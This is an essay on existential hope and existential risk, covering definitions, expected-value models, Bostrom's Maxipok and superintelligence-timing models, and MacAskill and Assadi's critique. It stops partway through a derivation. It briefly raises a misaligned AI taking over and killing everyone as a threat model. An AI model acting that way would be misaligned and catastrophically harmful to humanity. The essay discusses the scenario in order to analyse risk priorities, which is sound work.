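# Existential hope and existential risk reduction: whether a focus on opportunity helps or distracts policy

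## What existential hope means and how it relates to existential risk

Existential hope is the chance of an event that would make humanity's long-term future far better than anyone had reason to expect. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), a four-page report on definitions from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term as the counterpart of existential risk. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, that destroys most of what the future was likely to be worth. Both terms are used mainly in the debate over longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a major, or the main, consideration in what people do now.

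There are two disputes about existential hope. The priority question is whether work on the long-term future should aim to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as well as to secure survival itself. The philosopher William MacAskill raises it in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), where he separates humanity's chance of surviving from the quality of its future if it does. The framing question is whether presenting long-term policy through opportunities and good futures raises or lowers support for measures that protect against catastrophe. *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* (elteerkers and Skoglund, 2023) discusses both questions together under the label "very positive futures".

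A view about which goal matters most doesn't determine which message to use in public. Someone can hold that survival comes first and still campaign with pictures of a splendid future, because people need a reason to care whether humanity survives. Anders Sandberg, who has spent much of his career on existential risk, said in an interview quoted by elteerkers and Skoglund that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". Conversely, a government could accept MacAskill's view of where the value lies and still speak publicly only about preventing existential catastrophe. The essay *Against Maxipok* attacks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome without such a catastrophe, but a commenter pointed out that this rule is easier to coordinate around than its rivals. The United States, China and Russia might agree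 not to do things that end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

The two questions also need different evidence. The answer to the priority question depends on how good the likely futures are and whether anyone can change them lastingly. The framing question is about how voters and officials react to what they hear, which experiments can measure. If a hopeful message doubled support for a pandemic treaty, that would not show that the treaty was the best use of the effort. The framing question does depend on the priority question in one way, because calling hopeful talk a distraction assumes that it draws attention away from something more important, which is a claim about priorities.

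### From extinction to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at existential hope through a problem with the concept of existential risk. Their simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, which they like for its crispness, is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) observes that the extinction has to be premature, because the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case. The definition also shouldn't depend on the species boundary. If Homo sapiens evolved into another species that was just as intelligent and just as capable of well-being, the end of Homo sapiens need not be a catastrophe.

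Defining an existential catastrophe as an extinction event misses some cases. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everybody dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But the regime had already done most of the damage, and once it took hold, extinction was only a matter of time.

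Bostrom's definition handles this case. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to ruin, drastically and permanently, its "potential" to develop in a desirable way. The takeover ruins that potential, so it counts as the catastrophe, as it should. But potential comes in degrees, which causes trouble when Cotton-Barratt and Ord change the example to leave humanity a slight chance of escape. Denying that the takeover is a catastrophe seems wrong, since there is every reason to avoid it. If it is one, and humanity then escapes, the loss was never permanent.

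Greaves considers three accounts of "potential" that might rescue the definition. Potential could be the value of the best future that remains possible, but a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow does not rule out the best future and is surely still a catastrophe. It could be the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can, but a permanent dictatorship is bad precisely because humanity will not act well. Or it could be expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities, in which case the term "potential" adds nothing.

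Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, by extinction or otherwise, and existential risk as the chance of such an event. Ord later went back to defining these terms by potential in his book *The Precipice*. In the dictatorship example, if a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth roughly nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later closes off the last route of escape, expected value drops from 1 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe. This is slightly odd, because the second event destroys only about a hundredth as much value as the first, but it counts because they measure each loss as a fraction of the value that was left.

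The definition also depends on whose probabilities it uses. If astronomers found a comet on course for the earth, people's expectations for the future would immediately collapse, yet the discovery would not be the catastrophe and might save everyone. Readers raised this problem under the online announcement of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, and one of its two authors replied that the report specifies objective probabilities for this reason. He defined "objective" only loosely, suggesting the estimates of an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

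Greaves reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows it is permanent. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future falls sharply, but the discovery does not make the future any worse. Greaves therefore judges an event by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever it does not cause, a method called counterfactual imaging. The alternative, conditioning, judges an event by what one should expect on learning that it had happened, and so wrongly counts bad news as a disaster.

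"Value" is an even looser term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use it to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. One reader of the announcement complained that this makes the definition depend entirely on a vague word. For Christians, the reader said, proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax might count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that different moral views will sometimes pick out different events.

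Sandberg also pointed out a mathematical gap, on the blog that carries his post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. If value has no upper limit and enormous outcomes are not improbable enough, the expected value can be infinite or undefined, and then "most of it" has no meaning. He suggests comparing whole distributions instead, using the probability that the future turns out at least as good as each level of value. An event makes things worse if it lowers that probability at some levels and raises it at none, whether or not an expected value exists.

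### The opposite of a catastrophe

The opposite of a catastrophe, in this sense, is a rise in expected value. If humanity does escape from the regime, expected value jumps from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event an existential eucatastrophe if there is much more expected value after it than before. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

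Together, the two terms make sense of the escape. On the evidence at the time, avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, and later good luck made up for it. With only the word "catastrophe", one would have to say either that the takeover had been harmless all along or that the recovery did not matter.

Their main historical example is the origin of life. The future of a lifeless planet was probably worth very little, and the appearance of the first organisms may have raised its expected value enormously. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that they were not inevitable. More generally, getting past any "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for an improbable step on the road to an advanced civilisation, qualifies too. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and mentions the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly"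 advanced AI as future examples.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe the size of the required jump only as "much more", but the examples set a high bar. According to elteerkers and Skoglund, Cotton-Barratt has doubted that even successfully emulating whole human brains would count, because its effect on long-term expected value is unclear. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit where elteerkers works, uses the word more freely and has listed safe fusion energy as a candidate. With a bar that low, almost any promising invention becomes a source of existential hope, and the concept no longer closely parallels existential risk.

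### When less risk and more hope are the same thing

Greaves uses a small model to show that reducing existential risk and raising existential hope are often one project, rather than two competing for the same money. Let S be some very good development, such as the successful settlement of space. Suppose that the future is worth far more with S than without it, that a future without S is still worth far more than extinction, and that the probability of S is middling. Expected value would then rise greatly if S happened and fall greatly if it failed, so S is a eucatastrophe and its failure is a catastrophe. Anything that makes S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

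For example, suppose the future is worth 100 with S and 10 without it, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. If S has probability p, the expected value of the future is 100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 90p.

| Probability of S | Expected value now | Change if S happens | Change if S fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | +45 (82%) | −45 (82%) |
| 0.99 | 99.1 | +0.9 (1%) | −89.1 (90%) |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | +89.1 (817%) | −0.9 (8%) |

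At 0.5 both labels apply. At 0.99 only one does, which is the first of Greaves's two conditions under which the equivalence fails. S is then close to the status quo, so its arrival would hardly change anything, while its failure would be a disaster. Asteroid defence is an example, since everyone already expects a century without a large impact and nobody would call it a eucatastrophe. At 0.01, S would normally fail, and its success would multiply expected value by about nine. The origin of life on an unpromising planet is an example of this case.

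For every row of the table, raising the probability of S by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value, whether the starting probability is 0.01, 0.5 or 0.98. The starting probability therefore determines whether the work is called risk reduction, hope or both, but not how much a percentage point is worth. A funder's choice should depend on how much each point costs. Greaves similarly notes that seeking eucatastrophes is worthwhile only if some are plausible and people can influence them with a reasonable amount of resources. She leaves open whether these conditions hold.

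The labels also depend on the thresholds chosen. Greaves suggests 90% as the "large fraction" that makes a loss existential, and says that 50% would also be reasonable. At 50%, the failure of S is an existential catastrophe in the first two rows. At 90% it never is, since a future worth 10 always keeps slightly more than a tenth of what there was to lose. For gains, Greaves asks for an increase "comparable to or greater than" the existing expected value, and adding 45 to 55 arguably meets that standard. But she notes that one could require a gain of many times the existing value, in which case only the bottom row qualifies.

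This affects the priority question because a future worth 10 out of 100 is one in which humanity survives. MacAskill and Ord discussed this problem in the comments on Ord's post *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. MacAskill objected that "existential risk" conflates how long humanity lasts with how good its future is. He gave the example of a society that permanently adopts a somewhat mistaken theory of well-being and so produces less value than it could. Ord replied that he might count that as an existential catastrophe, since the error would be permanent and its consequences large. MacAskill's usage is narrower. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he counts only futures of nearly zero value as failures to survive, and thinks that people often use "existential catastrophe" this way. On Ord's usage, much of what MacAskill wants to do to improve surviving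 futures is already existential risk reduction. Some of the disagreement over priorities is therefore about what the term means, but the two could still differ over which work to fund.

Greaves's second condition concerns what counts as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one does not happen on any particular day. One might therefore call settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe, even if the odds of settlement were middling. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had noticed the same asymmetry. Bostrom's definition compares the actual future with the best one humanity could reach, so missing a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They accept this logic but find it clumsy, because if life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, it is strange to call billions of years in which nothing happened a catastrophe.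 A definite event that blocks the good outcome, such as permanently losing the technology for spaceflight, could still be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

The 2015 report ends with a more practical distinction, which holds up less well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that some people reduce existential risk by identifying and averting specific threats, while others increase existential hope by steering towards a world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes. Greaves finds the link between preparation and hope obscure. Preparation applies equally to good and bad surprises, and if what lies ahead is mostly danger, then preparing for it is a general, indirect form of risk reduction. The report's announcement rather supports her, since its example of an organisation raising existential hope was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

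One of the authors gave a reason for the distinction in the discussion under the announcement. He or she worried that a focus on risks draws too much attention to strategies that tackle them directly, when it might be better to aim for a good intermediate state of the world. This is a fair point about strategy, but it contrasts direct with indirect methods, and someone who cared only about survival could agree with it.

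### A chance and a state of mind

Alongside the technical sense of hope, Sandberg keeps the ordinary one, in which hope is something a person has, and borrows an analysis of it from the philosopher Jayne Waterworth. In this analysis, a person who hopes for something thinks of it as an uncertain possibility, desires it, desires that the desire be satisfied, and takes an anticipatory stance towards it. A hopeful person can still think the odds are terrible, whereas optimism is a general belief that good things are likely. Psychologists also measure hope as a trait, roughly the sense that one can reach one's goals and can think of ways to do so. Sandberg reports that this trait predicted achievement among law students, while optimism did not.

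How much people hope for a good future can differ completely from how likely it is. In Greaves's example of a secret dictatorship, people keep hoping for recovery all their lives, which is rational given what they know, even though there is almost no chance of it. The origin of life on earth was perhaps an enormous eucatastrophe, but nobody was around to hope for it. Greaves remarks that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone much gloomier about humanity's prospects without being an existential catastrophe. Likewise, a good day that makes someone more hopeful isn't a eucatastrophe.

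Hope can change the chances of a good outcome by changing what people do. It improves them if hopeful people work harder on defences against pandemics, but reduces them if those people conclude that things will sort themselves out. We need evidence to tell which happens, and this is easy to forget when the same word is used for both the attitude and the probability.

In the Quartz article *"Existential Hope" is the website the world needs*, Allison Duettmann, who started the Existential Hope website, writes that optimistic visions motivate people to act more than dystopian ones do. She then suggests that the best way to bring about a good long-term future might be to concentrate on the possibilities and not on the risks. This could mean that talking about possibilities is the best way to recruit people for long-term work of every kind, including defence against engineered diseases. It could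 also mean that people should work on the possibilities instead of the risks. Her claim about motivation, if true, supports the recruiting advice but not the advice about what to work on, because people drawn in by hopeful visions may still need to work on reducing risks.

A reader can also make the reverse mistake, deciding that eucatastrophes are not worth pursuing because hopeful talk sounds naive. The size of an opportunity and the resources needed to make it more likely do not depend on its advocates' tone.

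## The case for putting survival first

Like existential hope, the argument for putting survival first starts from how good the future could be. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by not having settled space yet. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every century of delay prevents about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. Counting simulated minds raises the estimate to about 10²⁹ lives a second, assuming that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that running one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom's argument requires only that the number be huge, which is true of both estimates.

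Bostrom argues that altruists should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, starting it a year late loses a billionth of it, and never starting it loses everything. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 1% of a billion years, the same as avoiding a delay of ten million years. For standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being no matter who has it or when, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

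Someone can accept this argument without being a utilitarian. It needs the assumptions that a good life does not count for less because many others exist, and that it does not count for much less because it lies far in the future. People who care about friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure can agree to both. (The title phrase has since drifted. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use it for what extinction would cost, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

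Bostrom later condensed the conclusion into Maxipok, his rule of thumb of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. This rule goes further than the 2003 calculation, which shows that a delay of a few decades is trivial next to a small change in risk, but doesn't compare reducing risk with improving the quality of the future. If the future would last a billion years, making all of it 5% worse would lose as much value as delaying it by 50 million years or raising existential risk by five percentage points. To justify Maxipok, Bostrom needs a further reason to think that people can't make permanent differences to the future's quality, or that such differences rarely matter.

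### If only people now alive count

Bostrom described an exception to the claim that delay is trivial in 2003. "Person-affecting" utilitarians care about the people who exist or will exist, and see no loss in happy people never coming into existence. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of those alive at the time, by perhaps 40 years each. Bostrom puts this in the same range as world poverty and disease, which makes it very important but not overriding. The stakes are higher if some people now alive have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy a settled galaxy. But they would need the technology to arrive before they die, as well as humanity to survive, so speed competes with safety as a priority.

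In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this exception into a series of models about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Such AI could cure ageing but might also kill everyone. Bostrom compares the choice to build it to that of a heart patient considering risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because not building it isn't safe either when about 170,000 people die every day.

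His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left to live. He assumes that with it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

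In reality, people could also wait to launch superintelligence until safety research has reduced the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of the best delay for people now alive, and the table below gives a few of the values. The last column discounts future years of life by 3% a year, for people who care less about what happens to them later.

| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Yearly fall in that chance | Best delay | Best delay with discounting |
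|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | a half | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | a hundredth | none | 29 years |
| 80% | a hundredth | 14 years | 76 years |

In the third row, a year of research at first lowers the risk that launching kills everyone by about five percentage points. About 2.5% of the population would die during that year, but a failed launch would have killed half of them anyway, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to about 19% and another year would lower it by less than two points. People who want to maximise their own life expectancy would then launch, despite the remaining risk.

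The same assumptions give a very different answer if all future lives count. With a billion years at stake and no other dangers, the best delay would be about 170 years, by which time the risk would be about one in a hundred million. If other dangers pose a 0.1% annual risk to humanity's survival, the best delay falls to about 38 years and the acceptable risk rises to just under 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, modelled this trade-off between AI risk and background risk, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that actors who value only their own survival should accept more risk. On the total view, then, delay matters mainly because humanity is exposed to other risks while it waits.

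In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, so most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first year or so after it is finished. The best plan is often to hurry until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until the system exists. A planner free to choose when to finish the system and when to launch it would launch 3.7 years earlier than the default, even with a pause of 1.3 years.

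These results depend heavily on the inputs. In the fourth row of the table, a 3% discount rate changes the result from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. Bostrom also does not claim that the models support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm. It might push research into secret programmes, leave behind a powerful system of control, or become permanent. Someone who puts humanity's survival first would have to take these dangers seriously too, since a permanent global tyranny is an existential catastrophe.

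The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build superintelligence, responded angrily in *Full speed ahead*. He read Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics disputed the model's idea of what is good for people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want not only long, healthy lives but also for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. He wrote that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides on the operation without regard to the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that people's concern for their children does favour waiting, but their concern for their ageing parents favours hurrying.

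A commenter called cousin_it thought the model omits fates worse than death. If the powerful make AI obey them alone, everyone else might live in servitude forever. If every failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 49%. Another reader asked why Bostrom had treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine, or in preserving people by freezing, would make longer delays better for those now alive.

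Bostrom also told his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view. The 2026 paper leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so it does not retract *Astronomical Waste*. But he added that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people who may be born thousands of years from now, and care little even about living people in other countries. A critic replied that people who care less about future generations still care whether there are any. That seems right, and it weakens the model as a guide to what the public wants, because the model treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of the people alive when it happens.

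### The world-government case

For those who do count future lives, the challenge to Maxipok comes from quality. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the full version of the essay *Against Maxipok*, accept that the far future matters enormously but deny that only existential risk should guide efforts to improve it. They split the value of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing useful, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if one takes the action. Counting a catastrophic future as worth zero, the action adds

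(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term the action's existential impact, because it comes from a change in the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from a change in how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Following Maxipok means choosing actions by their existential impact alone.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists have weapons capable of killing everyone, and that governments are considering a strong world government to stop them. The world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at all times. The probability of survival would rise from 0.99 (P₀) to 1 (P₁). If the future given survival is worth 100 without the world government (K₀), it is worth 95 with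 it (K₁). The existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Expected value falls from 99 to 95, a loss of about 4%, yet someone who follows Maxipok would support the world government.

The world government would be the better choice if the risk were more than 5%. The example also mentions only this century's risk. If terrorists posed a 1% risk every century, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries without the world government would be about 94%, so accepting a future worth 95 would already be slightly better. Whether a permanent institution is worthwhile often depends on whether the danger is temporary or lasting, which policymakers seldom know. Still, the example succeeds, because one plausible set of numbers is enough to show that Maxipok can lead to harm.

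### Near-best or near-worthless futures

Maxipok would be safe to follow if cases like this never arose. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that would rule them out "Dichotomy". It holds that possible futures form two tight clusters, one of very high value and one of almost none, with very little in between, and that no action can move the future outside them. A world government that makes the future 5% worse for ever would then be impossible, unless 5% counted as a small difference within the high-value cluster. People could improve the future only by shifting probability from the low-value cluster to the high-value one.

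Bostrom makes a similar but less absolute claim, that existential risk is a helpful concept when most plausible futures are either very good or very bad, and less helpful when they are spread out between the extremes. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe that futures divide this sharply.

Bostrom suggests that good enough civilisations may all approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it go. A society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value might inevitably go on to reach 90%. They object that an immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might find out what is good and not care. If learning moral truths tends to change people's motives, the dictator might also avoid learning them to keep their current motives.

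An economic version of the convergence argument relies on growing wealth rather than moral enlightenment. People's selfish wants have diminishing returns, so a second mansion adds less than the first. Their wish to do good may not diminish in this way, because saving two people is twice as good as saving one. Once people are rich enough, even those with only a weak wish to do good will therefore spend almost everything extra on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no such limit, such as living as long as possible or collecting star systems. Rivalry has a similar effect, because no amount of wealth can satisfy many people who each want to be the richest. People who do spend their wealth on what they believe is good may also be wrong about it, for example if they fill the galaxy with temples to their favourite god.

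A reader of the essay pointed out that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than something they already believe in, have a reason to pool their evidence. Their moral views should then converge, and so should the futures they build. If all futures in which humanity survives were about equally good, or equally mediocre, survival would again be the main thing to work on. But this argument requires most people in power to be willing to revise their moral views, so the dictator who refuses to listen is a counterexample here too.

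Another reason to believe in Dichotomy is that there may be a limit to how good things can get. If a hundred billion people were all free and wonderfully happy, with nature restored and almost no suffering, hardly anyone would exchange this for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If such a society is already close to the limit, many different futures in which humanity survives will be close to it too. A limit on value also avoids the paradoxes in which a tiny chance of enormous value outweighs everything else.

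The limit has to be in the right place, however. If it is too high, most surviving futures will not come near it, and if it is too low, the world may already be close to it, leaving the future little to add. A limit also makes what people should do today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on whether aliens exist, because both affect how much room is left below it. And if the universe already contains a vast population, humanity can only change the total slightly. A curve that levels off is almost straight over a small change, so someone who believes in the limit should act much like someone who doesn't.

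MacAskill and Assadi's most serious objection is that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Anyone who gives that future a probability above one in 10²² would have to conclude that human survival is bad on average, which conflicts with Maxipok. One reader found vast hells unlikely, because people whose lives are not worth living could end them. But those who run a hell might prevent this, and an unlikely future can still have a probability above one in 10²².

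The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer designed to generate as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. On this view, a civilisation that doesn't make valorium makes something thousands of times less valuable, so its future is worth almost nothing by comparison.

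Some of the evidence on how much better the best experiences are than others comes from people's reports of their own lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before an epileptic seizure in similar terms. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and a 99.9% chance of ten years of neutral experience. Most people would presumably choose the guaranteed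 ten years, which suggests that they do not regard the best possible experience as a thousand times better than the best they have had.

None of this settles much, because people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and evolution had no reason to make humans capable of it. Humans feel extreme pain more easily than extreme joy, probably because an animal can lose its life in a few minutes but can't gain a comparable benefit that quickly. Other minds might lack this bias. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest.

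They do reject one argument for it, that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, so the best is far better than almost all of them. The relevant comparison is with the likely uses of resources, which people choose for a purpose. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost all possible arrangements of matter are not working cars.

### Mixed futures and uncertain theories

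MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if valorium exists, Dichotomy would not follow, because different groups may divide the universe between them. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its potential value. Raising their share to 31% before space is settled would make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. The same objection applies to convergence if some groups start too far from the best path to converge on it.

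A reader questioned this because the differences between groups will average out if there are a great many of them. Most surviving futures would then have about the same total value, which would be difficult to change, so the priority would be to ensure that humanity reaches the division at all. This is a good reply if the groups are numerous and independent. But if there are only two or three blocs, or one ideology spreads through all the groups, the average could still change a lot.

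MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. If a distribution with two peaks is averaged with one spread evenly across the middle, the result has plenty in the middle. They admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures would be far better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories should count for more in the average, even if they are improbable. A person unsure whether the best uses of resources are ten or a thousand times better than the rest might act as if they were a thousand times better, because more would be at stake. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to a factor of a hundred thousand, then ten billion, and so on without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the weighting itself is at fault.

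Someone who gives up Dichotomy could still defend Maxipok by arguing that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over thousands of years, and only extinction lasts. But this argument supports a narrower rule of maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives in some form. An AI that killed everyone and carried on alone would satisfy that rule, so the rule would give no reason to work on preventing AI takeover, which Ord ranked as the highest priority in *The Precipice*. MacAskill and Assadi also think that values and institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to become extinct. For those who think survival isn't enough, the main issue is whether anyone can now improve the futures in which humanity survives.

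### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

All these objections treat Maxipok as a claim that is either true or false. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped define existential hope in 2015, says it is a "type error" to call Maxipok "false" (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Effective Altruism Forum). Bostrom presented it as at best a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer. One should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people might realistically follow.

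*Beyond Existential Risk* states Maxipok in a stricter form. It says that in the most important decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts he would have accepted this version even when he broadly accepted Maxipok. To refute it, MacAskill and Assadi need only show that there are good actions of another kind. To persuade people to drop Maxipok, they would have to give practical guidance for finding those actions and show that people who follow that guidance would do better on average. Cotton-Barratt thinks they make suggestions but don't argue for this last step. He has himself argued that other rules may work better than Maxipok, so he isn't simply defending it.

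The criticism is fair, but the world-government case shows only that Maxipok can fail, not how often. A rival rule such as "improve whatever is about to become permanent" could fail more often, because those who follow it must judge which values and institutions are better, and they may be wrong or self-serving. But some people have used Maxipok as more than a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt concedes that Bostrom sometimes writes in support of the stronger version, and the phrase "priority number one, two, three and four" seems too strong for a first approximation.

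Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, which he finds much more plausible. He suggests that most things that could become permanent and predictably lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible, which would make them existential catastrophes. Someone who follows Maxipok would already try to prevent a permanent dictatorship, or the permanent adoption of terrible values, and would lose little by ignoring the milder cases. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that does not.

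If he is right, the two sides disagree less about what to do than the title *Against Maxipok* suggests. They still disagree about how common the milder cases are, such as a world government that reduces future value by 5% or a slightly unfair division of space. Neither Cotton-Barratt nor MacAskill and Assadi have estimated how such cases compare in number or importance with the drastic ones. Cotton-Barratt offers his version as an intuition, and divisions of the universe among a few groups are a whole class of exceptions to it. For now, the weaker Dichotomy supports starting with existential risk but gives little reason to work on that alone.

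### What rivals can agree on

A rule of thumb is also more useful if people who disagree can follow it together. The commenter who thought Maxipok easier to coordinate around than its rivals said this was partly because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. Rival governments can want to avoid ruin for different reasons, but an argument over permanent values may leave some of them with a permanent loss. The commenter also feared that moving away from Maxipok would push people towards "pivotal acts", decisive steps by one group that settle the future for everyone else.

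The idea that rivals can cooperate against shared dangers when they can't agree on shared goals has some support from relations between the great powers. In *Little in Common*, the American policy institute RAND expected cooperation between the United States and its rivals China and Russia to be rare and narrow, and often limited to making their competition "safer". But RAND also found that the room for cooperation was already small and that mistrust was growing, so even an agreement limited to shared dangers may be out of reach. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese AI projects were level as dangerous systems came close, it might be feasible for both countries to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors to check that the computers were idle.

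However, this advantage applies more to preventing extinction than to Maxipok. Existential catastrophe also includes permanent tyranny and the permanent loss of most of what is valuable, and governments disagree about what those are. An authoritarian government could sign a treaty against engineered pandemics, but it would not sign one that defined the permanent survival of its own system as a catastrophe. A broader definition of catastrophe allows Maxipok to cover more of MacAskill's concerns, but makes rivals less likely to agree on it. The argument from agreement therefore works best with the narrow definition, while Cotton-Barratt's defence relies on the broad one.

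## The case that survival is not enough

In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that humanity will probably survive this century but will then probably achieve only a small part of what it could. If he is right, his objections to Maxipok matter in practice, and improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as securing survival. He stops short of calling it more important because he isn't sure how much anyone can do about it.

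### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill's model uses the same two quantities as the world-government example. He defines Surviving (S) as the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future, and Flourishing (F) as the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. He and the economist Philip Trammell derive the model in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), a supplement to the series.

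MacAskill and Trammell measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction scores 0 and a "best feasible future" scores 1. The best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile of a person's own estimates of how well things could go, so that person gives only a one in ten thousand chance to anything better. A future has "near-zero" value if it is within 0.1 percentage points of 0. In their model, humanity survives if nothing happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a near-zero future. They need the margin because a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, would be very unlikely to create a future worth exactly 0 if it took over, so a cut-off at exactly 0 would usually count its takeover as survival.

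The derivation starts by dividing the future according to whether humanity survives this century:

EV = S × (expected value if it survives) + (1 − S) × (expected value if it doesn't).

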